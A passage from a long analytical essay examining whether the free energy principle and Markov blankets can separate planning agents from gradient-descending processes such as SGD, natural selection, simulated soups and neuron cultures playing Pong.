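and let noise of strength 1 shake only θ₁. A kick that moves the pair from (0, 0) to (1, 0) leaves it on a slope that pulls θ₁ back and also pushes θ₂ below zero. The pair returns to the centre by a lower route. After a kick to (−1, 0), it returns by an upper route. Both routes run clockwise, so over time the pair sweeps out area clockwise, at an average of a quarter of a unit per unit of time. With equal noise on both weights, there is no net circulation.

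Chaudhari and Soatto looked for such motion by training a small network on shrunken images of handwritten digits for 100,000 passes through the data. They found slow components in the motion and correlations that lasted over long intervals, whereas random jitter around a fixed point would have had equal strength at every frequency. The slow components had no sharp peaks, so the experiment is better evidence for slow, structured motion than for the closed loops their theory predicts. The theory also assumes a unique stationary density and a circulating flow without sources or sinks. Even if the loops are real, they make the training run more like the circulation of a stirred liquid than like a person carrying out a plan.

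### Later tests of the analogy

Sadrtdinov, Klimov and colleagues tested the formula on small image-recognition networks in *SGD as Free Energy Minimization* (2025). They trained two sizes of network for 1.6 million steps at each of many learning rates. Only the larger size could fit every training image. For each run, they measured the average loss, estimated the entropy of the weights, and looked for a temperature at which that run had a lower free energy than the runs at other learning rates.

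Since they chose the temperature to make the formula hold, the test was whether a suitable temperature existed over a wide range and rose with the learning rate. It did for the smaller network. At low learning rates, the larger network's loss and entropy both kept falling and its temperature dropped towards zero, so it was simply minimising the loss.

A loss defined on a sphere shows why noise disappears in some cases and persists in others. Each training example has zero loss along one great circle. Two great circles always cross, and at a crossing neither example moves the weights, so the noise disappears. Three great circles generally have no point in common, so the examples keep moving the weights in different directions and the noise persists. The experiment supports the free-energy description where noise persists, but it is a weaker result than the 1998 theorem because it compares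 each run only with runs at other learning rates, not with every possible distribution, and measures entropy only approximately.

Other recent work also limits the comparison with Bayesian inference. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, argue that SGD with reasonable settings settles locally into a modified posterior that accounts for which regions of the weight space it can reach. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) finds that a noisy form of gradient descent drifts, at small learning rates, towards the highly degenerate solutions that Bayesian inference also favours, but the proof requires smoother functions than many neural networks use. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026), by contrast, finds that SGD on a simplified class of networks ends at a single point unless the training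 labels are noisy. A single point is a poor posterior because it represents complete certainty whatever the evidence.

Theory supports the circulating flow better than measurement does. *Is Stochastic Gradient Descent Effective?* (2025) notes that with real SGD noise, probability can keep flowing after the distribution stops changing. *Self-organized learning emerges from coherent coupling of critical neurons* (2025) similarly splits the force on the weights into a gradient and a rotating part. In their review, *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, Huang and Deng (2026) also accept persistent currents, but they cite papers from 2017 to 2021 for them, including Chaudhari and Soatto's own, so the review isn't independent confirmation. They add that the usual formula for temperature, the learning rate divided by the batch size, omits momentum and fails for large batches.

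According to *Thermodynamic Irreversibility of Training Algorithms* (2026), the irreversibility of training leads to a "universal preference" for learning trajectories that produce the least entropy. This preference is an average force that follows from the update rule, so a training algorithm can have it without comparing any trajectories.

### Natural selection and Bayes' rule

Natural selection changes the shares of different types in a population, and in the simplest case the arithmetic is the same as in Bayes' rule. Suppose 70 per cent of the beetles in a wood have thin shells and 30 per cent have thick ones. In a hard winter, one in five thin-shelled beetles and four in five thick-shelled ones survive. Of every 100 beetles, 14 thin-shelled and 24 thick-shelled ones remain, so the thin-shelled share falls from 70 to 37 per cent.

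These are the numbers for the farmer who saw a low yield and revised a belief about the soil. Each type's old share plays the part of a prior probability, its survival rate plays the part of a likelihood, and its new share is the posterior. The general rule is

new share = old share × survival rate ÷ average survival rate.

If growth is continuous, this becomes the replicator equation,

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄),

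where xᵢ is the share of type i, fᵢ is its growth rate and f̄ is the average growth rate. With constant growth rates, a period of length t has the same effect as a Bayesian update with likelihoods proportional to e^(fᵢt). The free energy falls just as the farmer's did. Here it is the divergence of a proposed set of shares from the old ones, minus the average logarithm of survival under the proposed shares.

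The new shares also carry information about something outside the population, because a biologist who counted the shells could infer that the winter had been hard. Natural selection therefore meets the requirement that seemed to favour agents, even though no one wrote a loss function for it.

The match with Bayes' rule has limits. If thick-shelled beetles compete mainly with each other, their survival rate falls as they become more common. The likelihood then depends on the prior, which Bayes' rule doesn't allow. Mutation also introduces new types, whereas Bayes' rule only redistributes probability among hypotheses already present.

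In *Am I Self-Conscious?* (2018), Friston accepts that evolution can be described as inference but denies that it is conscious. His reason is that evolution minimises surprisal but not expected surprisal. In effect, this applies the criterion of temporal depth to consciousness. The criterion classifies the beetles' case sensibly, since this winter's frost would favour thick shells even if they slowed breeding and every later winter were mild.

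But a process without foresight can produce behaviour that seems to allow for an uncertain future. Some desert plants leave part of their seed dormant each year. If a sprouted seed leaves four seeds in a wet year and none in a dry one, while a dormant seed simply survives, a lineage that sprouts all its seed dies out in the first dry year. One that sprouts half multiplies by 2.5 in a wet year and by 0.5 in a dry one, so it grows by 25 per cent over the two years. Past droughts wiped out the lineages that sprouted all their seed, so the surviving plants behave as if they were preparing for the next drought.

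### What a descending process can build

The plant's case also shows why the process and its product should be judged separately. Natural selection has no foresight, but it produced people, who plan. People also use contraception, so what they plan for can differ from what selection favoured.

The same distinction applies to machine learning. The free energy of a training run depends on the distribution of the weights during training. After training, the weights are fixed, and the network's behaviour involves other variables, such as the pieces on a chessboard. One chess network might have learned to match positions with stored replies, and another to compare possible continuations. If both choose the same moves on the training positions, they have the same loss. So we can't tell whether a network plans just from knowing that gradient descent produced it, and finding that it plans wouldn't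 show that the training run planned too.

*Selection vs Control* (2019), by the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski, draws a distinction that helps describe these cases. A selection process can try many candidates and keep the best. A control process, such as a thermostat or a missile guidance system, acts along a single path and can't undo its actions. Natural selection is a selection process, although its rejected candidates are real organisms that die. A training run follows a single path, but an engineer can restore an earlier set of weights and try again, so it falls between the two. A person who plans is a controller who selects among options in her head before acting.

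On this account, the planner has more in common with natural selection than with the thermostat. Unlike natural selection, though, she can reject a course of action without carrying it out. This fits Friston's reason for treating evolution differently, and the mechanism can be described without mentioning free energy. But Demski's distinction is between kinds of optimisation, so it doesn't settle whether a marble in a bowl is optimising anything.

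Alex Flint's *The Ground of Optimization* (2020) defines an optimising system as one that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, and continues to do so when something disturbs it along the way. A training run usually qualifies, as does a person building a house. Flint accepts that a ball in a basin qualifies too. The definition excludes a pebble on flat ground, because a kicked pebble stays where it lands, but it includes cooling tea. Its two conditions are close to Nagel's plasticity and persistence, so it has the same problem with systems that merely settle into equilibrium.

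Flint treats such systems as differing along several dimensions, one of which is retargetability, or how easily a small change to the system would give it a different target. Changing a few characters in a program can send a training run towards a different result, and turning a thermostat's dial gives it a new target temperature. A marble's target is the lowest point of its bowl, and moving that point normally means reshaping or tilting the whole bowl. Retargetability therefore usually separates the thermostat from the marble. But if the bowl had a screw under its rim that tilted it with a slight turn, the marble would be about as easy to retarget as the thermostat.

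## Simulations and experiments with living neurons

Proofs and solved examples show which systems a definition covers. Simulations and experiments can add to this because their results may surprise the people who run them. But a result is relevant to the boundary between agents and gradient-descending processes only if it would have come out differently without such a boundary. Researchers have simulated chemical soups and computer-game players, and have trained living neurons in dishes. Many of their tests could have failed, but very few could have failed because no such boundary exists.

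### A blanket in a simulated soup

Friston (2013), in *Life as we know it*, simulated a "primordial soup" of 128 units, which one can picture as large molecules. Each unit moves and carries three chemical quantities that fluctuate chaotically. Nearby units affect each other's chemistry. They attract each other weakly if their chemistry is synchronised, and repel each other strongly if they get too close. A pull towards the centre holds the soup together. A third of the units, chosen at random, respond to their neighbours' chemistry but can't influence it.

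Friston ran the soup for 2,048 simulated seconds and then looked for a blanket. He recorded in a matrix A which units had been close enough to interact at any time in the last 256 seconds. The matrix

B = A + Aᵀ + AᵀA

then links each unit to the members of its Markov blanket. Friston used B to score how strongly each unit belonged to the most interconnected cluster, and counted the eight highest scorers as internal. The other units that B linked to those eight became the blanket. The eight sat close together with the blanket around them, rather like the contents of a cell inside its membrane.

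This step was almost certain to find an inside, because Friston chose the number eight and every soup has eight highest-scoring units, even a soup that behaves like a gas. The ring around them is to be expected, since only nearby units interact. He also identified the blanket from the pattern of influences between units, which doesn't guarantee that the inside and outside are statistically independent given the blanket.

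Friston next ran a test that could have failed, asking whether the chemistry of the internal units could predict the movements of 82 external ones. As a control, he reversed the external movements in time, which destroys any real relation between the two. For five external units, the prediction was better than the best one in the control. Friston puts the probability of this happening by chance at 0.00052, but that is the probability for six or more units. For five or more, it is about 0.003. Both figures are valid only if the units are independent, but the units push on one another. The relation may well be real, but "prediction" here means correlation, because the analysis used internal activity from up to 16 seconds after a movement as well as before it. Friston compares the effect to pendulum clocks that synchronize through the beam they hang from.

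He then disabled the internal, sensory or active units in turn, so they could no longer influence their neighbours' chemistry. Each time the cluster fell apart within 512 seconds, while an undamaged cluster kept its shape. Friston takes this as a simple form of self-maintenance. But units in this soup attract each other only when their chemistry is in step, and the disabled units can no longer keep their neighbours in step. A drop of water would also fall apart if its molecules stopped attracting each other, and that wouldn't show that it had been maintaining itself.

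Friston saw that his argument might imply that lifelike behaviour is very common, since he thinks the universe probably contains an uncountable number of blankets. He conjectured that the blankets of living things have unusually low entropy, meaning that they change little compared with what is on either side. But he noted that a petrified stone has low entropy too, and suggested that solenoidal flow might distinguish living things from stones, though the simulation tested neither idea.

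### Finding moving blankets in data

Friston's method required him to know which units interacted. Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, start from measurements alone, and they let the blanket move, partly in answer to critics who say that things such as flames have no fixed one. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Take measurements of many small elements over time, such as the temperature at each point along a fuse.
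2. Assume that three sets of hidden, large-scale variables drive the measurements: one for an object, one for its boundary and one for its environment. The object and the environment can influence each other only through the boundary.
3. Give every element a label at every moment (object, boundary or environment). Its measurements depend only on the variables with the same label. Labels can change, but an element can't pass from object to environment without first joining the boundary.
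4. Starting from a guess, estimate the labels given the variables, then the variables given the labels, then the rules by which both change. Repeat many times.
5. Run the whole procedure at least ten times and keep the run with the lowest variational free energy.

The free energy in the last step measures how well the observer's model fits the data, so the object doesn't have to minimise anything. Beck and Ramstead say that the literature treats surprise minimisation "tautologically, not empirically", as something that things do. They claim instead that "labeling something as an object of a specific type minimizes my surprise".

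They tried the algorithm on four simulated systems:

- **Newton's cradle**, a row of five hanging balls that knock into each other. The most common solution labelled the moving balls as the object and the still ones as the environment, with a boundary that existed only during collisions. The second most common made the still balls the boundary, the moving ball on one side the object and the moving ball on the other side the environment.
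- **A burning fuse.** The best-scoring solution labelled the flame as the object and the front and back of the burning zone as its boundary. The environment's variables tracked the flame's position better than its internal variables did, and these seemed to represent only the heat released. Some lower-scoring runs labelled the burnt part of the fuse as the object.
- **The Lorenz attractor**, a single point that moves chaotically around two lobes. The algorithm labelled the point as an object near one lobe, as the environment near the other, and as a boundary in between.
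- **A simulated cell** that formed out of a soup of particles. The algorithm could use up to 11 objects and used five. Two of these were earlier and later stages of the membrane, and two were stages of the nucleus.

The algorithm therefore labels objects, boundaries and environments, but not agents. With the Lorenz attractor, swapping the labels "object" and "environment" would not make the description any worse. The algorithm also can't identify agents by type, because Beck and Ramstead count two objects as the same type if their boundaries behave alike, whatever happens inside them. A heater that follows a fixed rule and a heater that plans ahead would be the same type if they corrected the room's temperature in the same way.

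The score compares ways of dividing up a system. To test whether the system has a blanket at all, one would have to compare the best division with a model in which the object and environment can influence each other directly. If that model had the lower free energy, this would be evidence against a blanket. Even clear evidence for a blanket would not distinguish the cell from the flame, because both would have one.

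### Reactive, sentient and intentional players

In *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour* (2023), Friston, Salvatori and colleagues try to separate kinds of agent from simpler systems. They call behaviour reactive if the system responds without anticipating the result, as a thermostat does. They call it sentient if the system chooses actions by their predicted effects on its senses, which it scores using expected free energy. Intentional behaviour also aims at a particular end state, which may be many steps away. They suggest that insects might be sentient but not intentional, and that mammals might be both.

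This classification handles the thermostat better than the earlier one, which counted a smooth thermostat as a strange particle, but it has trouble with babies. Friston and colleagues say that a baby can't act intentionally, by definition, because it has no precise model of the hidden states of its world. Yet a baby reaching for a toy seems a fairly clear case of pursuing a goal.

They illustrate the distinction with the video game Pong, in which a player moves a paddle to return a bouncing ball. Their simulated court was five squares wide and six high. The player had 30 on-off sensors, one for each square, and could move the paddle one square left or right or leave it still. The player started with no information about what any state of the game looked like or about its control of the paddle. Whenever it missed the ball, all its sensors received random input.

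The player learned that misses led to unpredictable sensations. Expected free energy is high for such states, so the player began to avoid them. After about 150 steps of continual misses, it started to have rallies of up to seven hits. On a court eight squares wide and four high, learning took about twice as long and no rally was longer than four hits. This player could avoid a miss only when one was about to happen, and on the wider court that was often too late.

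Friston and colleagues then added backward induction, a method from dynamic programming. Their version of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, in which a player moves coloured balls between three towers to reach a target arrangement, shows how it works. Start from the target and list every arrangement one move away from it. Then list every arrangement from which one can reach those, and continue until the present arrangement appears. If it first appears after five rounds, the target is five moves away, and the next move has to lead to an arrangement on the four-move list. A move to any other arrangement receives a large cost, H. The probability of each action u is then

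P(u) = σ(−G − H),

where G is the action's expected free energy and σ turns the scores into probabilities.

The player only needs to look one move ahead, because the lists contain information about the distant goal. In a test of 100 puzzles with 12 moves allowed for each, a player without backward induction solved none that needed five or more moves, while a player with it solved all 100, including some that needed at least eight. In the harder version of Pong, backward induction raised rallies to between four and six hits after about a minute of simulated time, and the player was playing fluently by three minutes.

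These comparisons could have had the opposite result, so they are good evidence that backward induction helps. They are weaker evidence for a boundary, because the programmers built in the difference between the players. In Pong, they specified the target states as those in which the paddle hits the ball.

Skill also doesn't distinguish reactive players from intentional ones. Friston and colleagues classify a player that looks up its moves in a learned table as reactive. But a table with the right move for every position of the ball and paddle and every direction of travel would keep a rally going on the wider court as long as the intentional player could. The two would differ if someone changed the goal. In another of the simulations, a player explored a maze for 256 steps, then received a target location and found a route of about 20 steps to it without further practice. A table of the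 best moves towards one location would be useless for reaching another.

This is a form of Flint's retargetability that no marble has. It comes from searching a map of the maze, which a reward-maximising program could also do. Friston and colleagues claim that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, can't explain either sentient or intentional behaviour. Their simulations don't establish this, because both players use active inference. One could also describe a burst of noise after each miss as a penalty, which a reward-maximiser would learn to avoid.

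### Neurons in a game of Pong

The simulated game imitates an experiment with living cells. Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022), in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, grew cortical neurons on a chip covered with electrodes. Some came from mouse embryos and some from human stem cells. Eight electrodes signalled the ball's position by which electrode was active and how fast it pulsed. Activity in one region of the culture moved the paddle up, and activity in another moved it down.

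After a hit, all the electrodes delivered the same brief signal. After a miss, the culture received four seconds of unpredictable stimulation and the ball restarted in a random direction. Kagan and colleagues reasoned from the free energy principle that the neurons would come to avoid whatever led to unpredictable input.

The first experiment covered 399 sessions of 20 minutes each:

| What controlled the paddle | Sessions | Longer rallies after the first five minutes? |
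|---|---|---|
| Mouse neurons | 101 | Yes (t = 6.15) |
| Human neurons | 138 | Yes (t = 10.44) |
| Neurons that received no information about the game | 42 | No |
| A chip with nutrient fluid but no cells | 80 | No |
| Random noise from a computer | 38 | No |

The t values measure how reliable a change is, not its size. If each compares the end of a session with its own beginning, the average gains were about 0.6 standard deviations for mouse neurons and 0.9 for human ones. The 239 sessions with playing neurons came from only 20 cultures, so they provide less evidence than 239 independent sessions would. Part of the human cultures' gain came from a poor start, since they did worse than the chips with no cells in the first five minutes. In the last 15 minutes, both kinds of neuron had longer average rallies than every control group, but their advantage on other measures was less consistent.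 For example, human cultures had more rallies of over three hits than the random-noise control, but not significantly more than the other two controls. The learning did not reliably last from one day to the next.

A second experiment, with 486 sessions, varied what happened after a miss. Some cultures received the unpredictable stimulation as before, and others received silence followed by a random restart. The rest received no feedback; the ball bounced and play continued. Only the cultures with unpredictable stimulation improved significantly during a session. Those that received silence also ended up better than those with no feedback, but by a smaller margin than those with unpredictable stimulation.

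The experiment was a real test because the three groups could have done equally well. It shows that the cultures' behaviour, unlike a marble's, depends on its consequences. But a thermostat's behaviour also depends on feedback, so a gradient-descending process can pass the same test.

One measurement fits the theory badly. Kagan and colleagues used the entropy of the neurons' activity to approximate average surprise, and predicted that it would rise after unpredictable stimulation. It did, but it rose even more after silence. If cultures learn by avoiding states that raise entropy, they should have learned more from silence than from unpredictable stimulation, but they learned less. Kagan and colleagues respond that activity inside a culture need not be as unpredictable as its input. They add that minimising entropy may be too simple an account of adaptive behaviour, and they call their results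 supportive but not conclusive.

The word "sentience" in the title was also disputed. Kagan and colleagues call a system sentient if it is "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. Balci and others objected in *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (2023). Friston and colleagues replied by tying the word to planning, and left open whether their approach could ever account for subjective experience. This stricter definition makes it harder to support the claim that the cultures are sentient. Friston and colleagues' evidence that the neurons plan is that a simulated player that plans produces similar short rallies, but a reactive player with a half-learned table could produce short rallies too.

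### Rat neurons and a fitted model

The second experiment with living cells tested more precise predictions but gave the neurons nothing to control. In *Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks*, Isomura, Kotani and colleagues (2023) stimulated cultures of rat neurons through 32 electrodes. Two hidden sources, each randomly on or off, determined the stimulation. Sixteen electrodes followed the first source 75 per cent of the time and the second 25 per cent, and the other 16 did the reverse. The task resembles following one voice among several at a party. *Cultured Cortical Neurons Can Perform Blind Source Separation* had already reported that such cultures come to respond selectively to each source. In *In vitro neural networks minimise variational free energy*, Isomura and Friston (2018) had compared the cultures' responses with those of an ideal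 Bayesian observer.

The new step was to predict the learning in advance. Each culture received the same sequence of 256 patterns in each of 100 sessions. Isomura and colleagues grouped the responsive neurons by the source they preferred, and modelled the two groups as a simple network with adjustable connections and firing thresholds. They worked backwards from the equation for the network's activity to a cost function that the activity minimises. Earlier work had proved that this function has the same form as the variational free energy of a particular generative model. In that model, a neuron's activity stands for a belief about whether a source is on, its connections for beliefs about how the sources mix, and its threshold for a prior belief about how often the source is on.

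Isomura and colleagues estimated the connections and thresholds from the first ten sessions. They assumed that the connections would change by moving down the slope of the free energy, and predicted the other 90 sessions without looking at the recordings. Across 30 experiments, the error in the predicted connection strengths stayed below 4 per cent, and they report that they could predict more than 80 per cent of the neurons' responses in the last session. *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction* (2025), a review of such experiments, describes the study as the most direct evidence yet that these networks perform variational inference.

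The 4 per cent figure deserves less weight than the one for the neurons' responses. It is a squared error, so it allows for typical discrepancies of up to a fifth of the connections' overall strength. The "observed" connections are also estimates from fitting the same model to later recordings, so the comparison is partly between the model and itself. The neurons' responses are a more direct test, although the cultures received the same sequence in every session and were never tested on a new one.

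Isomura and colleagues also gave some cultures drugs. One made the neurons more excitable and another made them less so, and both disrupted learning. The model gave the same pattern when they changed its prior probability that a source was on from 0.5 to 0.8 or 0.2. But most theories of learning would also predict that a large change in excitability impairs learning, so this result doesn't favour theirs by much. When they changed how thoroughly the sources were mixed, the estimated connections moved down the new free-energy landscape, and free energy fell faster when the task was easier.

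Judging how much free energy contributed to the success requires comparing the model's errors with those of rival models fitted to the same ten sessions. The simplest rival predicts no change after the tenth session, and a more serious one uses a different rule for how connections change. The rule that Isomura and colleagues derived strengthens connections between cells that are active together and keeps overall activity within limits. Neuroscientists had already proposed rules that do each of these things without mentioning free energy, and anyone who combined them in the same way for other reasons would make the same predictions.

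If the model is right, learning in these cultures is a gradient-descending process. That doesn't settle whether the trained cultures plan, just as it doesn't for a trained artificial network. The experiment gives no reason to think they do, since their activity did not affect the stimulation they received.

### Testing the principle and testing a model of it

If the neurons in Kagan and colleagues' experiment had learned to miss the ball, the prediction would have failed, but the result would not have refuted the free energy principle, because one could say that the neurons expected noise and acted to bring it about. The complete class theorem allows this kind of redescription.

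Friston and his co-authors accept that the principle by itself is nearly a tautology. Isomura and colleagues acknowledge that some people consider it irrefutable, and reply that one can still ask whether it predicts how a particular system will respond. This is a fair reply, but the experiment then tests a particular generative model and a particular learning rule. Its result can count for or against those two, but would provide little evidence about whether agents differ in kind from other systems that minimise free energy.

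In a more informative experiment, competing accounts would predict different results. In the Pong experiment, the signal after a hit came at 100 pulses a second for a tenth of a second, and the stimulation after a miss came at five pulses a second for four seconds, so the two differed in rate and duration as well as predictability. Kagan and colleagues note that rapid firing can strengthen connections, so the signal after a hit might have reinforced successful activity whether or not it was predictable. One could equalise the rate, duration and strength of the two signals, then give some cultures the predictable signal after a miss and the unpredictable one after a hit, with a predictable restart in both cases. If neurons avoid unpredictable input, these cultures should learn to miss the ball.

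*Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* (2025) compares the Pong-playing cultures with deep reinforcement learning, in which artificial neural networks learn from rewards. The "sample efficiency" in the title means how much experience a learner needs. A difference in learning speed wouldn't show what the cultures were learning to achieve, since two programs trained on the same reward can learn at different speeds.

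The experiment with reversed signals could show what the neurons avoid, but not whether they plan. To test for planning, one could train a culture to hit the ball, then disconnect it from the paddle and let a computer play. The culture would still receive signals about the ball, but noise would now follow every hit. Once the paddle was reconnected, a culture that chose actions by their consequences should avoid the ball from the first serve, while one that had only acquired a reflex should keep hitting it until further practice changed the reflex. A control group would need the same amount of noise at random moments, in case noise alone disrupted play. Proponents of each account would also have to state beforehand how quickly the culture could learn without playing. Otherwise, a defender of planning could explain away a failure by saying that the neurons hadn't yet updated their model.

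## Whether Markov blankets lie in the world or in the model

In the free energy principle, a Markov blanket marks where a thing ends. But whether a set of variables forms a blanket depends on which other variables the modeler includes. A principled boundary between agents and other systems should depend on the systems themselves, so this looks like a reason not to base one on blankets. The dispute over this argument involves two easily confused questions, where a system ends and whether it is an agent. Kirchhoff and colleagues, for example, say that anything with a Markov blanket can be thought of as a rudimentary agent, which would settle both questions at once.

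### Pearl blankets and Friston blankets

*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) illustrates Pearl's original idea with a burglar alarm. A burglar or a neighbour's cat can cause movement in a house, and either movement or a power surge can set off the alarm. The movement's Markov blanket consists of the burglar, the cat, the alarm and the power surge.

These four things don't physically surround the movement. The blanket is useful because it reduces the amount of calculation. In a preprint of the paper, Bruineberg and colleagues work through a network with 18 hidden variables, where updating the belief about one variable would normally mean averaging over the other 17. The variable they choose has a blanket of six, so averaging over those six is enough. They call this kind of blanket a Pearl blanket. It belongs to a model, and people who use one to speed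 up a calculation don't assume it is a physical part of the house.

A Friston blanket, by contrast, would be a real boundary between an agent and its surroundings, such as the membrane of a cell. Bruineberg and colleagues show how easily writers switch from one kind to the other. In 2018 Allen and Friston wrote that an organism's boundary "can be described as a Markov blanket", which is a claim about a model. On the next page they wrote that a system's existence depends on conserving its boundary, "known technically as a Markov blanket". This second claim treats the blanket as a physical boundary, since a cell's existence depends on its membrane and not on whether anyone models it.

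Getting from a Pearl blanket to a Friston blanket takes several extra assumptions. Every variable in a network has a Pearl blanket, so someone first has to decide which variables are internal. They also have to decide which influences count. The units in Friston's simulated soup affected each other's motion and chemistry, but he used only the chemical influences to find the blanket, and Bruineberg and colleagues see no justification for leaving out the rest. The blanket must then divide into sensory and active states. Finally, one has to assume that the internal variables make up an agent that infers what is outside.

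Their example of the knee-jerk reflex shows how much depends on these decisions. A doctor intends to test the reflex and strikes the patient's knee with a hammer, which makes neurons in the spinal cord fire. The patient can also make these neurons fire by deciding to kick, which sends a motor command from the cortex. The neurons move the leg, but somebody else could also move it by kicking it. The blanket depends on which variable counts as internal and on how much detail the model contains:

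| Internal variable | Its blanket |
|---|---|
| The patient's motor command | The patient's intention, the spinal neurons and the hammer |
| The spinal neurons | The hammer, the motor command, the leg's movement and the other person's kick |
| The patient's motor command, in a model that includes the tendon | The patient's intention, the spinal neurons and the tendon |

The hammer is in the blanket of the motor command because it is another possible cause of the neurons' firing. Suppose that the hammer strikes half the time, that the patient independently decides to kick one time in ten, and that the neurons fire whenever either happens and not otherwise. If the neurons fire, there is an 18 per cent chance that the patient decided to kick. If they fire and the hammer missed, the patient must have decided to kick. We therefore learn something about activity in the patient's cortex from whether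 the hammer struck, but it is odd to count the hammer as part of the patient's boundary.

Counting the spinal neurons as internal doesn't help. The hammer and the patient's motor command both influence the neurons directly, so both would be sensory states. Bruineberg and colleagues ask whether the neurons then infer the doctor's intentions from the hammer, and remark that such neurons would be a very unusual agent. Adding the tendon to the model removes the hammer from the blanket of the motor command, although nothing about the patient has changed. More detail could always be added, since, as the philosopher Anderson noted in 2017, there is always some cause closer to the brain than the last one included.

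Once someone has chosen the variables, the facts about hammers, tendons and nerves determine which variables form the blanket, so blankets aren't a matter of opinion. The coarse and detailed models can both be correct. But there are many correct blankets, and there is no statistical reason to prefer the one that follows the patient's skin.

### Maps of things that behave like maps

Bruineberg and colleagues recommend separating two research programmes. In one, "inference with a model", someone uses a model to work out something hidden, as when a neuroscientist infers a mental process from changes in the magnetic field around the head. Any Markov blanket in the model is a tool. This is still true if the brain itself uses a model, because the blanket then belongs to the brain's model of the world and isn't the edge of the brain.

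In "inference within a model", a scientist describes a whole system and treats one part of it as inferring the state of another, as Friston did with the soup. Bruineberg and colleagues think that only this approach could show where agents end, but that the conclusion would then rest on metaphysical premises rather than on the mathematics. They accuse proponents of confusing the map with the territory by treating a feature of a description as a feature of the thing described. They also cite Andrews and van Es, who argued in 2020 against a realist reading of the principle's mathematics.

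Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022), in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy*, reply that the free energy principle doesn't confuse the map with the territory. On their account, the scientist's model is a map of things that themselves behave as if they were maps, because their internal states track what is outside them.

This answers the charge of confusion, but it makes the principle less useful for identifying agents. Ramstead and colleagues count anything that estimates the parameters of a probability distribution as inferring, and they accept that most things qualify at some level of description. They also conclude from the symmetry between a particle and its surroundings that the environment "is also an agent that models the particle", which critics might have offered as an absurd consequence of the view.

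They also argue that the principle provides the best possible model of a physical thing, given what one knows about it. They base this on the principle's equivalence to constrained maximum entropy, a standard method for choosing probabilities. This method selects the most spread-out distribution that fits the known facts, since any other would assume something extra.

But this method takes the list of possible outcomes as given. If we know only that a die has six faces, the method gives a six a probability of one sixth when we list every face as an outcome, but one half when we list only "six" and "not six". Likewise, the method can't show that we have chosen the right variables for drawing a boundary. Ramstead and colleagues themselves say that the result in any particular case depends mostly on the choice of model.

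Kiverstein and Kirchhoff (2022), in *Scientific Realism about Friston blankets without Literalism*, defend a middle position. They think Bruineberg and colleagues commit a "literalist fallacy" by assuming that Friston blankets can represent real boundaries only if organisms literally have Markov blankets. The general point seems right, since a contour line on a map represents a real slope even though there is no line on the hillside.

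However, a surveyor can measure the slope without the map and check the contour line against that measurement. To check a cell's blanket in the same way, a biologist would compare it with the membrane, which she can see through a microscope. The blanket would then represent a boundary she already knew about. It could represent the surface of a pebble equally well, so realism about blankets helps determine where a system ends but not whether it is an agent.

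### One body with many boundaries

Some philosophers welcome the abundance of blankets. Jakob Hohwy argued that a blanket seals the mind off from the world, which conflicts with theories that the mind extends into the body and its tools. Clark replies in *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket* that a living agent has more than one blanket, that these can change, and that this supports those theories. On a view like Clark's, a blind person's cane could fall inside the boundary while she walks with it and outside when she puts it down.

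One published commentary on Bruineberg and colleagues' paper argues that a general theory of agenthood shouldn't be expected to provide a single boundary, and that relying on extra assumptions to draw one is neither arbitrary nor a sign that the boundary is only a useful fiction. This seems fair, since someone studying how hermit crabs breathe may treat the shell as part of the crab's surroundings, while someone studying how gulls catch them may treat it as part of the crab. Both can be right, and the crab looks for food either way. But if the boundary can move while the agent stays the same, having a particular boundary is not what makes it an agent.

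It also becomes harder to claim that the mathematics alone determines the boundary. Bruineberg and colleagues quote a 2019 paper by Ramstead and others that describes Markov blankets as a result of a system's dynamics, so that biological systems produce their own boundaries. But the same paper later refers to "placing our Markov blanket around Homo sapiens".

The argument about the "Markov blanket trick" raises the opposite worry, that some things have no blanket. In *One person's modus ponens*, Ramstead agrees with Raja and colleagues that the trick works by describing the inside of a system with a blanket as inferring the causes of what happens at its surface. He reconstructs their objection as an argument that the free energy principle describes only systems with blankets, and so doesn't describe some interesting systems that have none.

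Ramstead accepts the logic but rejects the claim that some interesting systems have no blanket. He relies on Sakthivadivel's work on approximate blankets, which uses an index that is zero for a perfect blanket and tends towards zero as a system gets larger. He concludes that nearly all large systems have blankets in this weaker sense, and suggests this may help with things whose edges keep changing, such as candle flames. He also proposes reading "internal" and "external" as "tracking" and "tracked". The state of a person's gut then counts as external to the brain because the brain tracks it, although the gut is inside the body.

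If Ramstead is right, having a blanket doesn't distinguish agents from anything else of a reasonable size. The new labels also make blankets even less like ordinary boundaries, since the line between the tracking and the tracked can run through the middle of an animal.

Nave (2022), in another of the commentaries, thinks that stable blankets fit living things especially badly because living systems, unlike machines, continually destroy and rebuild their boundaries and their other parts. She argues that stable blankets are not a feature of organisms, or of any model that captures what organisms need to exist. One could ignore the rebuilding in a model of how an animal regulates its temperature, but not in a general theory of what keeps the animal alive. Ramstead hopes that approximate blankets can allow for this turnover of material, although stable blankets still fit inert objects better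 than living ones.

### A bacterium on a grid

Researchers in agent foundations, who look for mathematical definitions of agents, had a similar problem when they tried to define Markov blankets for things that move. In November 2023, Abram Demski published an argument he credited to Sam Eisenstat that no Markov blanket can follow an agent whose movements depend on its surroundings.

A model could divide a bacterium's surroundings into a row of fixed grid cells, with a variable for the contents of each cell at each step. The bacterium starts in one cell and moves one cell to the left or right at each step, depending on where it detects more sugar. Drawing a blanket around it means choosing which of these variables are inside. This is easy at the start, but after one step the bacterium could be in either of two cells. Counting both as inside would include a cell that contains only water, and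 counting just one might leave the bacterium out. After ten steps it could be in any of 11 cells, and ten of them don't contain it.

Watching where the bacterium goes doesn't solve the problem, because a Markov blanket is defined by the variables' joint probabilities before their values are known. Once all the values are known, no variable adds information about another, so any set of variables is trivially a blanket.

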